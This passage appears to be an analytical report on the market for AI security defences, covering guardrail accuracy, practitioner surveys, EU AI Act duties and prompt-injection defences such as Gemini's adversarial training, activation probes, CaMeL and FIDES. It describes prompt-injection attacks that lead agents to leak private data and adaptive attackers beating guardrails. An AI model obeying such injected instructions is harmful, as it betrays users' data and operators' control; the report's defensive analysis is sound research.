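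A guardrail can also make attacks take more work. Someone who sends the same crude injection to thousands of shops may not bother to rewrite it for the few that block it. A patient attacker with a valuable target is less likely to be deterred, and Prompt Shields costs so little per message that practicing against it takes mostly time. Many companies also use the same guardrail, so an attack that gets past it at one may work at the others until the provider updates it. A guardrail still seems worth its low price for most chatbots, but it doesn't justify giving a chatbot tools that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled them.

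### Why customers can't easily check for themselves

A customer can measure a guardrail's precision by checking the requests it flags. Measuring recall is much harder, because the missed attacks are among the requests it didn't flag. In the earlier example of a million requests, about 996,500 were not flagged and 415 of those were attacks, or one in 2,400, so someone would have to read about 24,000 unflagged requests to find ten attacks.

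Often nobody is allowed to check a guardrail's decisions by reading what users wrote. Privacy policies and contracts may forbid staff to read it, and some AI services promise not to keep it. The operator then knows what the guardrail decided but not whether it was right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), all of Microsoft, propose a partial solution in *CorrectGuard*. Microsoft sells a guardrail and has many customers with such restrictions.

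Their method uses a second model as a checker, which receives a prompt and the guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision was correct. Developers prepare the checker with labelled public data, then run it on private traffic that no person sees. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, Faulkner and colleagues prepared the checker on 12 of 13 public datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. They used three open guardrails as stand-ins for commercial ones. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, using the best checker for each guardrail, which was always OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt.

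| Guardrail | Harmful inputs missed | Guardrail's decisions that were correct | Checker's predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 49% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 46% | 68% | 79% |

The checker is useful, but it is effectively another guardrail, because reversing a decision it correctly flags as wrong gives the right answer. A company willing to accept the delay and the price could therefore use GPT-5.4 to screen its traffic in the first place. In *BELLS-O*, where the instructions were much shorter, GPT-5.4 took nearly a second per prompt and cost $0.94 per 1,000 prompts, more than twice Microsoft's price for checking 1,000 short messages.

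Faulkner and colleagues also tried checkers that cost less to run and give each decision a probability of being correct. These ranked decisions fairly well. Depending on the guardrail, the best of them could pick out between 38% and 52% of decisions with an error rate of 15%, leaving the rest for a stronger model to examine. But the probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, so customers can't use them to work out what share of attacks the guardrail is missing, which most customers would want to know.

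Some customers don't allow even a model to read their users' text. For them, Faulkner and colleagues converted each prompt into a scrambled numerical fingerprint meant to conceal the wording. A checker given only these fingerprints was at most three percentage points more accurate than simply trusting the guardrail, and with Qwen3Guard it was slightly less accurate.

The stronger checker also had weaknesses. With Granite Guardian, the two best versions outperformed the guardrail on 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was a set of prompts from LLMail-Inject, the Microsoft contest in which people adapted their attacks to the defences.

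## What do buyers ask for and pay for?

Some buyers have to decide whether to buy a guardrail without being able to measure how well it works. Researchers have asked practitioners which attacks they fear and which defences they have, but very little public information exists about how much they spend. Most evidence about demand therefore describes attitudes, which are a poor predictor of spending.

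### What practitioners feared

The best-known evidence is still *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), the Microsoft study behind the toolkit Counterfit. It is based on interviews at 28 organisations with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and ten were cybersecurity companies. This group should have been among the most likely to want protection from adversarial attacks in 2020.

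All 28 considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five claimed a working knowledge of the subject. One security analyst called it "futuristic" and worried more about phishing and ordinary malware. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools. (The better-known figure of 25 out of 28, from the paper's introduction, seems to include three government organisations that didn't answer properly.)

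Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one, but adversarial examples clearly came near the bottom. A model hardened against altered inputs would have addressed the main worry of only two of these organisations. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) likewise reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and theft of their models.

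Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine learning frameworks were already secure against these attacks because large companies had released them. Ten of the 28 organisations used machine learning as a cloud service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Buyers who think a product already includes a defence are unlikely to pay extra for one.

The sample was small, included no start-ups and came mostly from the US and Europe. The interviewers also worked for a company that sells cloud services and security software, though the answers gave little sign that buyers were ready to spend money.

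*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports on an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, 24 of whom (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five of the 24 described attacks on machine learning, and in two of those, both involving self-driving cars, the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Of the other descriptions, nine were too vague to classify, six were data breaches, and four were ordinary security incidents, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

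The other three were job seekers gaming a recruitment system, a vague report of systems retrained to give false outputs, and an unusual case of poisoning in which people hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. None of these attackers seems to have needed an algorithm from a research paper.

The true rate of attacks could be higher, because organisations may not notice them and because as many as 35 respondents were academics without industry experience. But Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so their respondents probably knew more about these attacks than most practitioners do.

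### After companies adopted language models

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of practitioners' attitudes and one of the smallest, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had found security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. About two-thirds thought security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. Respondents with education in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, while education in machine learning showed no clear link to concern. Either result could be due to chance, because the study ran several statistical tests on only 12 people's answers.

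The professionals also rated ethics above convenience and money as a reason to adopt defences. This is weak evidence about purchases, because their answers didn't commit them to spending anything. In a second study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. That result is useful for teachers but isn't evidence of what companies buy.

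Official statistics give a better idea of ordinary businesses. According to DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it in late 2025. (DSIT is the UK's technology ministry.) Of those, 24% had practices or processes for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. As a share of all businesses, that is

$$0.31 \times 0.24 \approx 7.4\%$$

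Some of the others were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet. But a "practice" could be as simple as a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot, so the share that pays for a guardrail is presumably well below 7%. In Microsoft's interviews, three of 25 organisations secured their models, but that figure can't be compared with the 24% because Microsoft interviewed mostly large organisations that built machine learning systems.

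Even security professionals don't always use the safeguards they recommend. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. Many were keen to adopt language models despite doubts about their reliability, and cited competitive pressure. They recommended giving the model access to relevant documents, training it further, or running it on the company's own hardware, but few had done so. These measures mainly address reliability and confidentiality, so defences against deliberate manipulation may be rarer still.

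Ignorance seems to be less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. Prompt injection ranks first in a widely used list of risks for language model applications, and customers can add a guardrail without training a model. But competition gives companies a reason to launch an AI system now, and they often have no equally immediate reason to secure it.

### Do most companies need robust models?

Weak demand may also be sensible. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that most companies should manage the risk through the design of the whole system. When they published a revised version in 2025, Raff worked at CrowdStrike, a security company, Farris at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Benaroch at Syracuse University.

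Their argument begins with the costs of hardening, which are worth paying only if attacks are common or harmful enough. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening it, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

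The left side is the average cost per input with the ordinary model, on the pessimistic assumption that every attack succeeds. The right side is the average cost with the robust model, assuming it fails on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If ordinary mistakes and successful attacks cost the same, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, hardening can lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. In the experiments by Madry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by far more than that, though newer methods do better.

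Raff and colleagues combine three kinds of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge and judge only two of the nine combinations to be realistic threats for an average company. Both are evasion attacks, one by attackers who know little about how the model works and the other by attackers who know part of it. Attackers with full knowledge have usually broken into the company already and can do damage more easily in other ways. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis, for example, could change the written record instead.

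The researchers consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical for the average company, although Microsoft's interviewees feared it most. They acknowledge that these ratings rest on their own judgement. The sabotaged labels in the 2022 survey show that poisoning does happen, but a company could catch that kind without a robust model by having several people label each example.

Changes outside the model can often reduce the remaining risk at lower cost. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label to detect later tampering. It can also require an account to use the model, add hand-written rules, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and manually check a random sample of decisions. In one of eight cases that Raff and colleagues examine, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition in a government invoicing system,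 and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser.

In another case, researchers found text that made the antivirus product Cylance treat malicious files as harmless. They could study the product closely because the company sold it to home users. For this case, Raff and colleagues accept robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies. They recommend that banks, governments and companies that supply models to others pay special attention to it, and they expect more companies to need it as easier ways of attacking them disappear.

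### Testing the argument on fraud and email

Suppose a bank uses a model with 95% accuracy to score card payments for fraud. Hardening would lower its accuracy by one point, attackers manipulate one payment in 1,000 to fool the model, and an ordinary mistake costs the bank $5 in staff time and annoyed customers. Solving the equation for the cost of a successful attack gives the point at which hardening starts to pay:

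$$c_a = \frac{c_n(1-p)z}{p(A-z)} = \frac{5 \times 0.999 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.94} \approx 53$$

The bank should consider a robust model if the average successful attack costs it more than about $53. This threshold supports the exception for banks. Even if hardening stopped only half the attacks, the threshold would be about $100, excluding training costs.

Whether hardening is worth the money also depends on the rest of the system. If the bank asks customers to confirm suspicious payments on their phones, and this stops nine-tenths of the attacks that fool the model, the average loss from those attacks falls by nine-tenths. Hardening would then pay for itself only if a successful attack cost the bank at least about $530. The bank should probably add the confirmation first and see how much fraud is left.

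The bank would also need a good estimate of how often attacks occur, and the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend can be expensive when attacks are rare. If investigators examine 3,000 payments and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. In this example, hardening is already worth considering at a rate of one in 1,000, so the bank would need a larger sample to rule hardening out.

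The equation is harder to apply to an agent that reads a company's email, because it compares an ordinary model with a robust one, and nobody sells a language model that reliably ignores every hidden instruction. The company has to rely on the design of the system around the model. For example, it could require an employee's approval before the agent sends anything outside the company, which would block that way of leaking data even if the model obeyed an attacker.

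An agent that answers customers, however, has to write to outsiders. The company could instead let it see only the sender's records while it handles that sender's message. This would prevent many leaks, but it would make the agent less useful, rather than less accurate, because it could no longer answer questions that require other records.

The claim that attacks are unlikely is also weaker for email. It depends on attackers having easier options than attacking machine learning, but writing an email is about as easy as any attack. Raff and colleagues deliberately excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. That was reasonable for a study of automated attacks on models, but many prompt injections are text that someone wrote by hand. Raff and colleagues' advice to change the system therefore applies better to the email agent than their estimate of the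 risk does.

### What turns concern into spending

Incidents seem to influence demand for security measures. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations had more measures such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. This doesn't prove that incidents cause spending, because organisations with better monitoring may also notice more attacks.

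Most incidents cost businesses little. DSIT and the Home Office put the median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach at £0. In the UK survey, 61% of the businesses that had suffered a cybersecurity breach or attack took some action to prevent another, most commonly a change to training or staffing. Most of these incidents were phishing rather than attacks on AI, but their low cost may explain why a company would send its staff a reminder instead of buying a product.

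Insurers could require better protection, as they sometimes do for fire. In one survey, 47% of UK businesses had some insurance against cyber risks. The survey doesn't show whether insurers ask about prompt injection or charge less to businesses with guardrails, so it isn't evidence that insurance creates demand for guardrails or other defenses against prompt injection.

Customers can put pressure on their suppliers. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) quotes someone responsible for a company's IT risk, who complains that "every single vendor" feeds the company's private data into models that attackers can trick. But only 15% of UK businesses review the cybersecurity risks of their immediate suppliers. Among large businesses, 48% do, so a start-up that sells to banks will face many more questions than one that sells to small shops.

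Vendors' answers to such questions can leave out performance results. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, gives AI vendors a form with 23 open questions about their systems. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms. On 21 of them, vendors gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on public data. One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing".

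Vendors had reasons to be vague. Completed forms may be public, so a detailed answer can help competitors or create legal risk, and some vendors regarded the form mainly as advertising. The coalition checks whether forms are complete but largely leaves each government to judge the answers. Many officials lack the expertise to do this, and one said they cared only about how a product solved the problem. The form still gave buyers and vendors a starting point for more detailed conversations, which some interviewees considered its main value.

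Governments often fall back on audits of the vendor. Kuehnert and colleagues found that governments treat certificates such as SOC 2, which covers a company's controls for protecting data, as a sign of basic competence. Such a certificate can show that a vendor restricts access to its servers and has a plan for incidents, but not how often the vendor's chatbot follows instructions from a malicious web page.

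### What Article 15 requires

Laws can create demand for robustness even when customers don't ask for it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, including the feedback loops that can arise when a system keeps learning, and covers attacks under "cybersecurity".

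Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered model components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers almost every kind of attack in the research literature. But Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require any particular defence, such as adversarial training or a guardrail.

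The Act may help buyers more through Article 13, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. However, providers assess their own compliance for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 15 would normally cover neither the fraud model nor the email agent. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. An ordinary email assistant isn't on the list. Article 15 could therefore require a bank to defend its loan model against adversarial examples but not its fraud model, even though criminals have more reason to attack the fraud model.

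The duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay removes much of the urgency, but a bank that signs a three-year contract for a loan model now still has a reason to ask how the vendor will comply.

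Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to test them adversarially. This creates more direct demand for red teaming, though from a handful of companies that can do much of the work themselves.

### How a list becomes a checklist

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks of language model applications. Prompt injection came first in the 2025 edition, as *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) notes. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks and defences in much more detail than OWASP's high-level list, according to *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025). Buyers can more easily turn the shorter list into a purchasing form, because they can make each risk a question without understanding the research.

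Vendors then match their features to the questions. They cite a guardrail in response to the question about prompt injection, and a filter for personal data in response to the one about leaks. They can do the same with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, because it divides risk management into many separate tasks, including evaluating and documenting a system's security. IBM sells an add-on preloaded with this framework, the EU AI Act and other rules, so that customers can compare their AI systems with the requirements.

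Such lists remind buyers of risks they would otherwise overlook and help security staff argue for a budget. Three-quarters of UK businesses interested in AI have no practices for securing it, so asking whether any control exists is a sensible start.

Products that perform very differently can get the same answer to a yes-or-no question. In the Dutch test, Cisco's guardrail caught more than twice as many harmful prompts as Amazon's, yet both vendors could truthfully say they offer protection. If their customers ask nothing more, Cisco gets no reward for catching more. A vendor with limited money would then do better to add a feature for the next item on the list than to improve the one it has.

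Checklists work much better for deterministic defences than for detectors. "Can the agent send data outside the company without approval?" has a definite answer, which an engineer can confirm by reading the settings and trying the tool. "Do you detect prompt injection?" needs several follow-up questions about recall, false positives, the attacks used, when the test was run and by whom. The furniture retailer could learn more from one precise question about its chatbot's tools than from a guardrail vendor's completed checklist.

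### Purchases and claims about demand

Vendors present compliance as a major reason to buy. When IBM connected its products for AI security and AI governance, it advertised support for 12 regulatory and industry frameworks, according to Verdict's *IBM unveils unified AI security and governance software* (2025). The security product included automated red teaming. IBM named two clients of its consulting business, the British building society Nationwide and the telecoms group e&, but Verdict reports no sales figures and doesn't say which features either client used. The announcement shows what IBM expected customers to want, which is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase, though IBM probably has some knowledge of demand because it sells to thousands of businesses.

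The growth figures from Promptfoo and HiddenLayer are closer to evidence of purchases, since both companies reported paying customers. But the figures come from the sellers and cover whole platforms. A customer that pays HiddenLayer to scan downloaded models for tampering may have little interest in its prompt injection detector. Gartner's estimate of spending on AI security tools also combines defences that came from adversarial robustness research with ordinary access controls and monitoring.

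The US military's funding of GARD is one of the clearest public examples of a buyer paying specifically for this research. The military was an unusual buyer because it had determined enemies and was willing to pay for research that might not work. A commercial customer is more likely to get a guardrail as one item on a cloud bill, or to find it already switched on, like Microsoft's shield against direct attacks. The number of customers using that shield would therefore be a poor measure of how many would have chosen to pay for it.

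## Why do providers sell some defences and not others?

Weak demand helps explain why most companies pay little for protection, but not why providers mainly sell guardrails. One hypothesis is that guardrails are the easiest defence to sell because they work with any model, need no retraining and add little delay, and because providers can update them centrally and bill per use.

Guardrails do well on all five properties. They are weakest on delay, since some guard models take nearly a second per prompt. But anyone could arrive at this list by looking at guardrails, so their good match is unsurprising. Defences that lack some of the properties are a better test of the list. The scores in this table are rough judgements.

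| Defence | Any model | No retraining | Little delay | Central updates | Billing per use | Form by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Paid service |
| Training the model against injection | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part of Gemini |
| Detection from activations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Part of Gemini, against cyber misuse |
| Design patterns for agents | Yes | Yes | Varies | No | No | Published advice |
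| Tracking the origin of data | Yes | Yes | Varies | Partly | Possible | Free experimental code |

### Training Gemini to resist injection

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team generated conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and had access to invented private data. Automated attacks produced thousands of injections that made the model leak the data. For each injection, the team added a warning to the prompt to get a better response, and kept that response only if the model had ignored the injection and done what the user asked. Training on these examples taught Gemini to do the same without the warning.

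The team then tested Gemini 2.5 with three automated attackers that adapted to it. The table shows how often the attackers stole a passport number from Gemini 2.5 and from Gemini 2.0. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email: 2.0 | Email: 2.5 | Calendar: 2.0 | Calendar: 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
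| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across these six comparisons. Training almost eliminated the attacks made of random-looking text (beam search) but did much less against those in ordinary language. The most successful method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, came from research at Robust Intelligence. Testing with old attacks would have made the training look much more effective, because 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% on its successor.

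In the calendar test, a simple warning placed after the untrusted text worked better than training. With the warning, Tree of Attacks with Pruning succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% of the time when Shi and colleagues combined the warning with the trained model. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which is unhelpful to someone who wants an assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. The researchers also suspect that the warning suits their simple test unusually well.

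Training lacks three of the five properties, because it protects only Gemini, requires retraining and has no separate price, but Google shipped it anyway. A developer that is already training its next model can add this data without persuading any customer to buy it, and Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of quality on other tasks. Google also has its own assistants to protect, and it lists adversarial training and model hardening among its defences for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace, its office software. The furniture retailer would get this protection if it built its chatbot on Gemini 2.5, but not if it used another company's model.

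### Reading a model's activations

As a language model reads, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. TaskTracker uses them to detect when a document has changed what the model is trying to do. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, most of them at Microsoft, record the activations $a$ after the model has read the user's request, and again after it has also read the document. They then take the difference:

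$$\Delta = a(\text{request} + \text{document}) - a(\text{request})$$

A small linear classifier predicts whether a new instruction caused this difference. It doesn't have to distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones, because no instruction should come from the document. The method leaves the language model unchanged.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared TaskTracker with two guardrails using ROC AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen document containing an injection as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

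| Detector | Researchers' test set | Harder internal test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | – | 0.989 |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

TaskTracker's advantage over Prompt Shields was small, and on the harder set it needed retraining to do better. It is also much less convenient to sell, because each model needs its own version and whoever runs the detector needs access to the model's activations. A customer who rents a model usually sees only its text. According to Ho in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Microsoft was still describing this approach as research in December 2024. Microsoft did so again in July 2025, and there is no clear public sign that TaskTracker has become a product since.

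Google, however, now runs detectors of this general kind, called probes, in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose findings informed them, describes small classifiers that use Gemini's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes these activations anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the prompt, and the best probes were about as accurate. When the researchers passed the 8% of prompts that were hardest for the probe to classify to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

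The probes have serious limits. Earlier designs worked on short prompts but failed on long ones, so Kramár and colleagues had to develop new designs. They also concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) still gives a reason to use probes alongside ordinary guardrails. In its experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

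A company that runs its own model can therefore use a defence that would be awkward to sell to anyone else. Its choice may also depend on whom the defence protects. Google has more to lose if Gemini helps someone attack a hospital's computers than if an injection fools the retailer's chatbot. This may partly explain why activation detectors for misuse reached a product while TaskTracker stayed in research, though the two projects belong to different companies and other explanations are possible.

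### Design patterns that customers build themselves

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. The researchers came from universities and from companies including IBM and Google. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents that satisfy this principle, at least in part.

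| Pattern | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual model | A model with tools directs another without tools, which does all the reading of untrusted text |
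| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software then runs it on the untrusted text |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply |

With the action selector, the retailer's chatbot could show a buyer her order or open a refund case. It would never read the product page, so the hidden instruction couldn't affect it. But it also couldn't tell her whether hot cups will mark the table, if that information is only on the product page.

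Other patterns let an assistant do more tasks but give it less protection. Suppose an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. An attacker who plants an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, because the assistant settled on it before reading the calendar, but can still change what the email says.

When the defence is a design pattern for agents, a provider has nothing to update or meter. The customer's developers have to choose a pattern, rebuild the agent around it and decide which functions to give up. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile, because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

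### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, implements "code, then execute". The model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that origin before allowing a tool to act. Willison, who had earlier proposed the dual-model pattern, welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He had seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years.

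CaMeL needs no retraining and no access to a model's internals, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents as an advantage for companies that can't retrain the models they use. The same paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make programs hard to analyse before they run, which weakens CaMeL's guarantees. There is no clear public sign of a commercial product built on CaMeL.

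Microsoft's FIDES follows a similar idea and has come closer to being a product. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may see it. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both has the label

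$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking. Before each action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. It doesn't ask the model's opinion, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model.

A crude version of this would stop an agent from doing much after it read a single web page. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it only a reference to the stored text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer questions about it. In the retailer's case, the main model could pass the product description on to a buyer without reading the instruction hidden in it.

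Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows how many injections actually succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
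| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In their summary, Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent is subject to the same policy checks. Averaged across the four columns of results, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, the basic agent with checks 42%, and the ordinary, unprotected agent 84%. A company that switched from the unprotected agent to FIDES would therefore lose about four in ten of the tasks its agent used to complete. A stronger model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

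Better models can't recover all of the loss, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The zero in the table applies only to what the policies cover. A malicious email can still make the second model write a false summary of that email, even though it can't make the agent send money.

### From the FIDES paper to free code

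On May 20, 2026, a year after the paper, Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its open-source software for building agents. Shruti Tople, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote the announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The feature is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. According to Microsoft's documentation, it works only in Python so far. Microsoft has also built an experimental version into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, but that version doesn't yet cover all the assistant's tools.

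Developers still have to label the data that each tool returns and state what each sensitive tool will accept. Microsoft also offers a gateway that adds labels to existing tools, but for each tool someone has to describe its output, write a function that works out the labels, and write or choose a policy. For 20 tools, that is 60 small jobs. Mistakes can be dangerous, and Microsoft's descriptions conflict on what happens if a developer forgets a label. According to the announcement, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted, but according to the documentation, it treats the output as untrusted by default. Developers should test this before relying on it.

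Defences can reach customers without being convenient to sell, as FIDES and Gemini's training and probes did. The five properties are better at predicting which defences are sold separately, since guardrails are the only ones in the comparison that have all five and the only ones that customers buy separately. The sample is small, though, and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks don't fit neatly. Customers have to supply and correct their own rules, much as they write policies for FIDES, but Amazon still bills for every check, so Microsoft could presumably charge for policy checks too.

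### Why Microsoft gives FIDES away

Microsoft's stated reasons are to get feedback and establish a standard. Its researchers want to add labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and hope that other developers will build on their prototypes. A labelling system does little good if only Microsoft's tools use it. Charging for it now would slow adoption, and a company that helps set the standard can later sell products that rely on it.

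Free code can also bring in money immediately. The FIDES examples run on models in Microsoft's Foundry, including a cheaper one that reads the untrusted text. A developer who copies them pays nothing for the defence but pays for calls to both models. She could connect other models instead, so the examples make Foundry convenient without locking her in. Similarly, PyRIT is free, but Microsoft charges for a service that judges its attacks. Microsoft doesn't present model sales as the motive in its announcement, but a platform company can afford to give away security that makes customers more willing to run agents on its platform.

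### Secrecy about detectors

Microsoft publishes the code for FIDES and TaskTracker but not for Prompt Shields, which even Abdelnabi and colleagues call "a proprietary black-box classifier". They also can't release the harder test set of about 13,000 examples.

The ROC AUC of 0.988 reported for Prompt Shields is one of the few performance figures from Microsoft's own researchers, but buyers can't tell from it how many injections the product would catch at the false positive rate they accept. A detector that scores 1.2% of clean documents above every injection, and ranks everything else correctly, has a ROC AUC of 0.988 but catches nothing if the customer accepts only 1% false positives. Another detector with the same ROC AUC could catch nearly every injection at that setting.

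Microsoft doesn't give a reason for the secrecy in any of these documents. The obvious reasons are that details would help attackers and competitors. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but attackers in Google DeepMind's experiments usually needed only a few thousand queries, and spent less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shi and colleagues tested defences against attackers who adapted to them, so as not to rely on obscurity. Protecting details doesn't explain why a provider withholds error rates, which reveal very little about how a detector works.

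### Terms that restrict benchmarking

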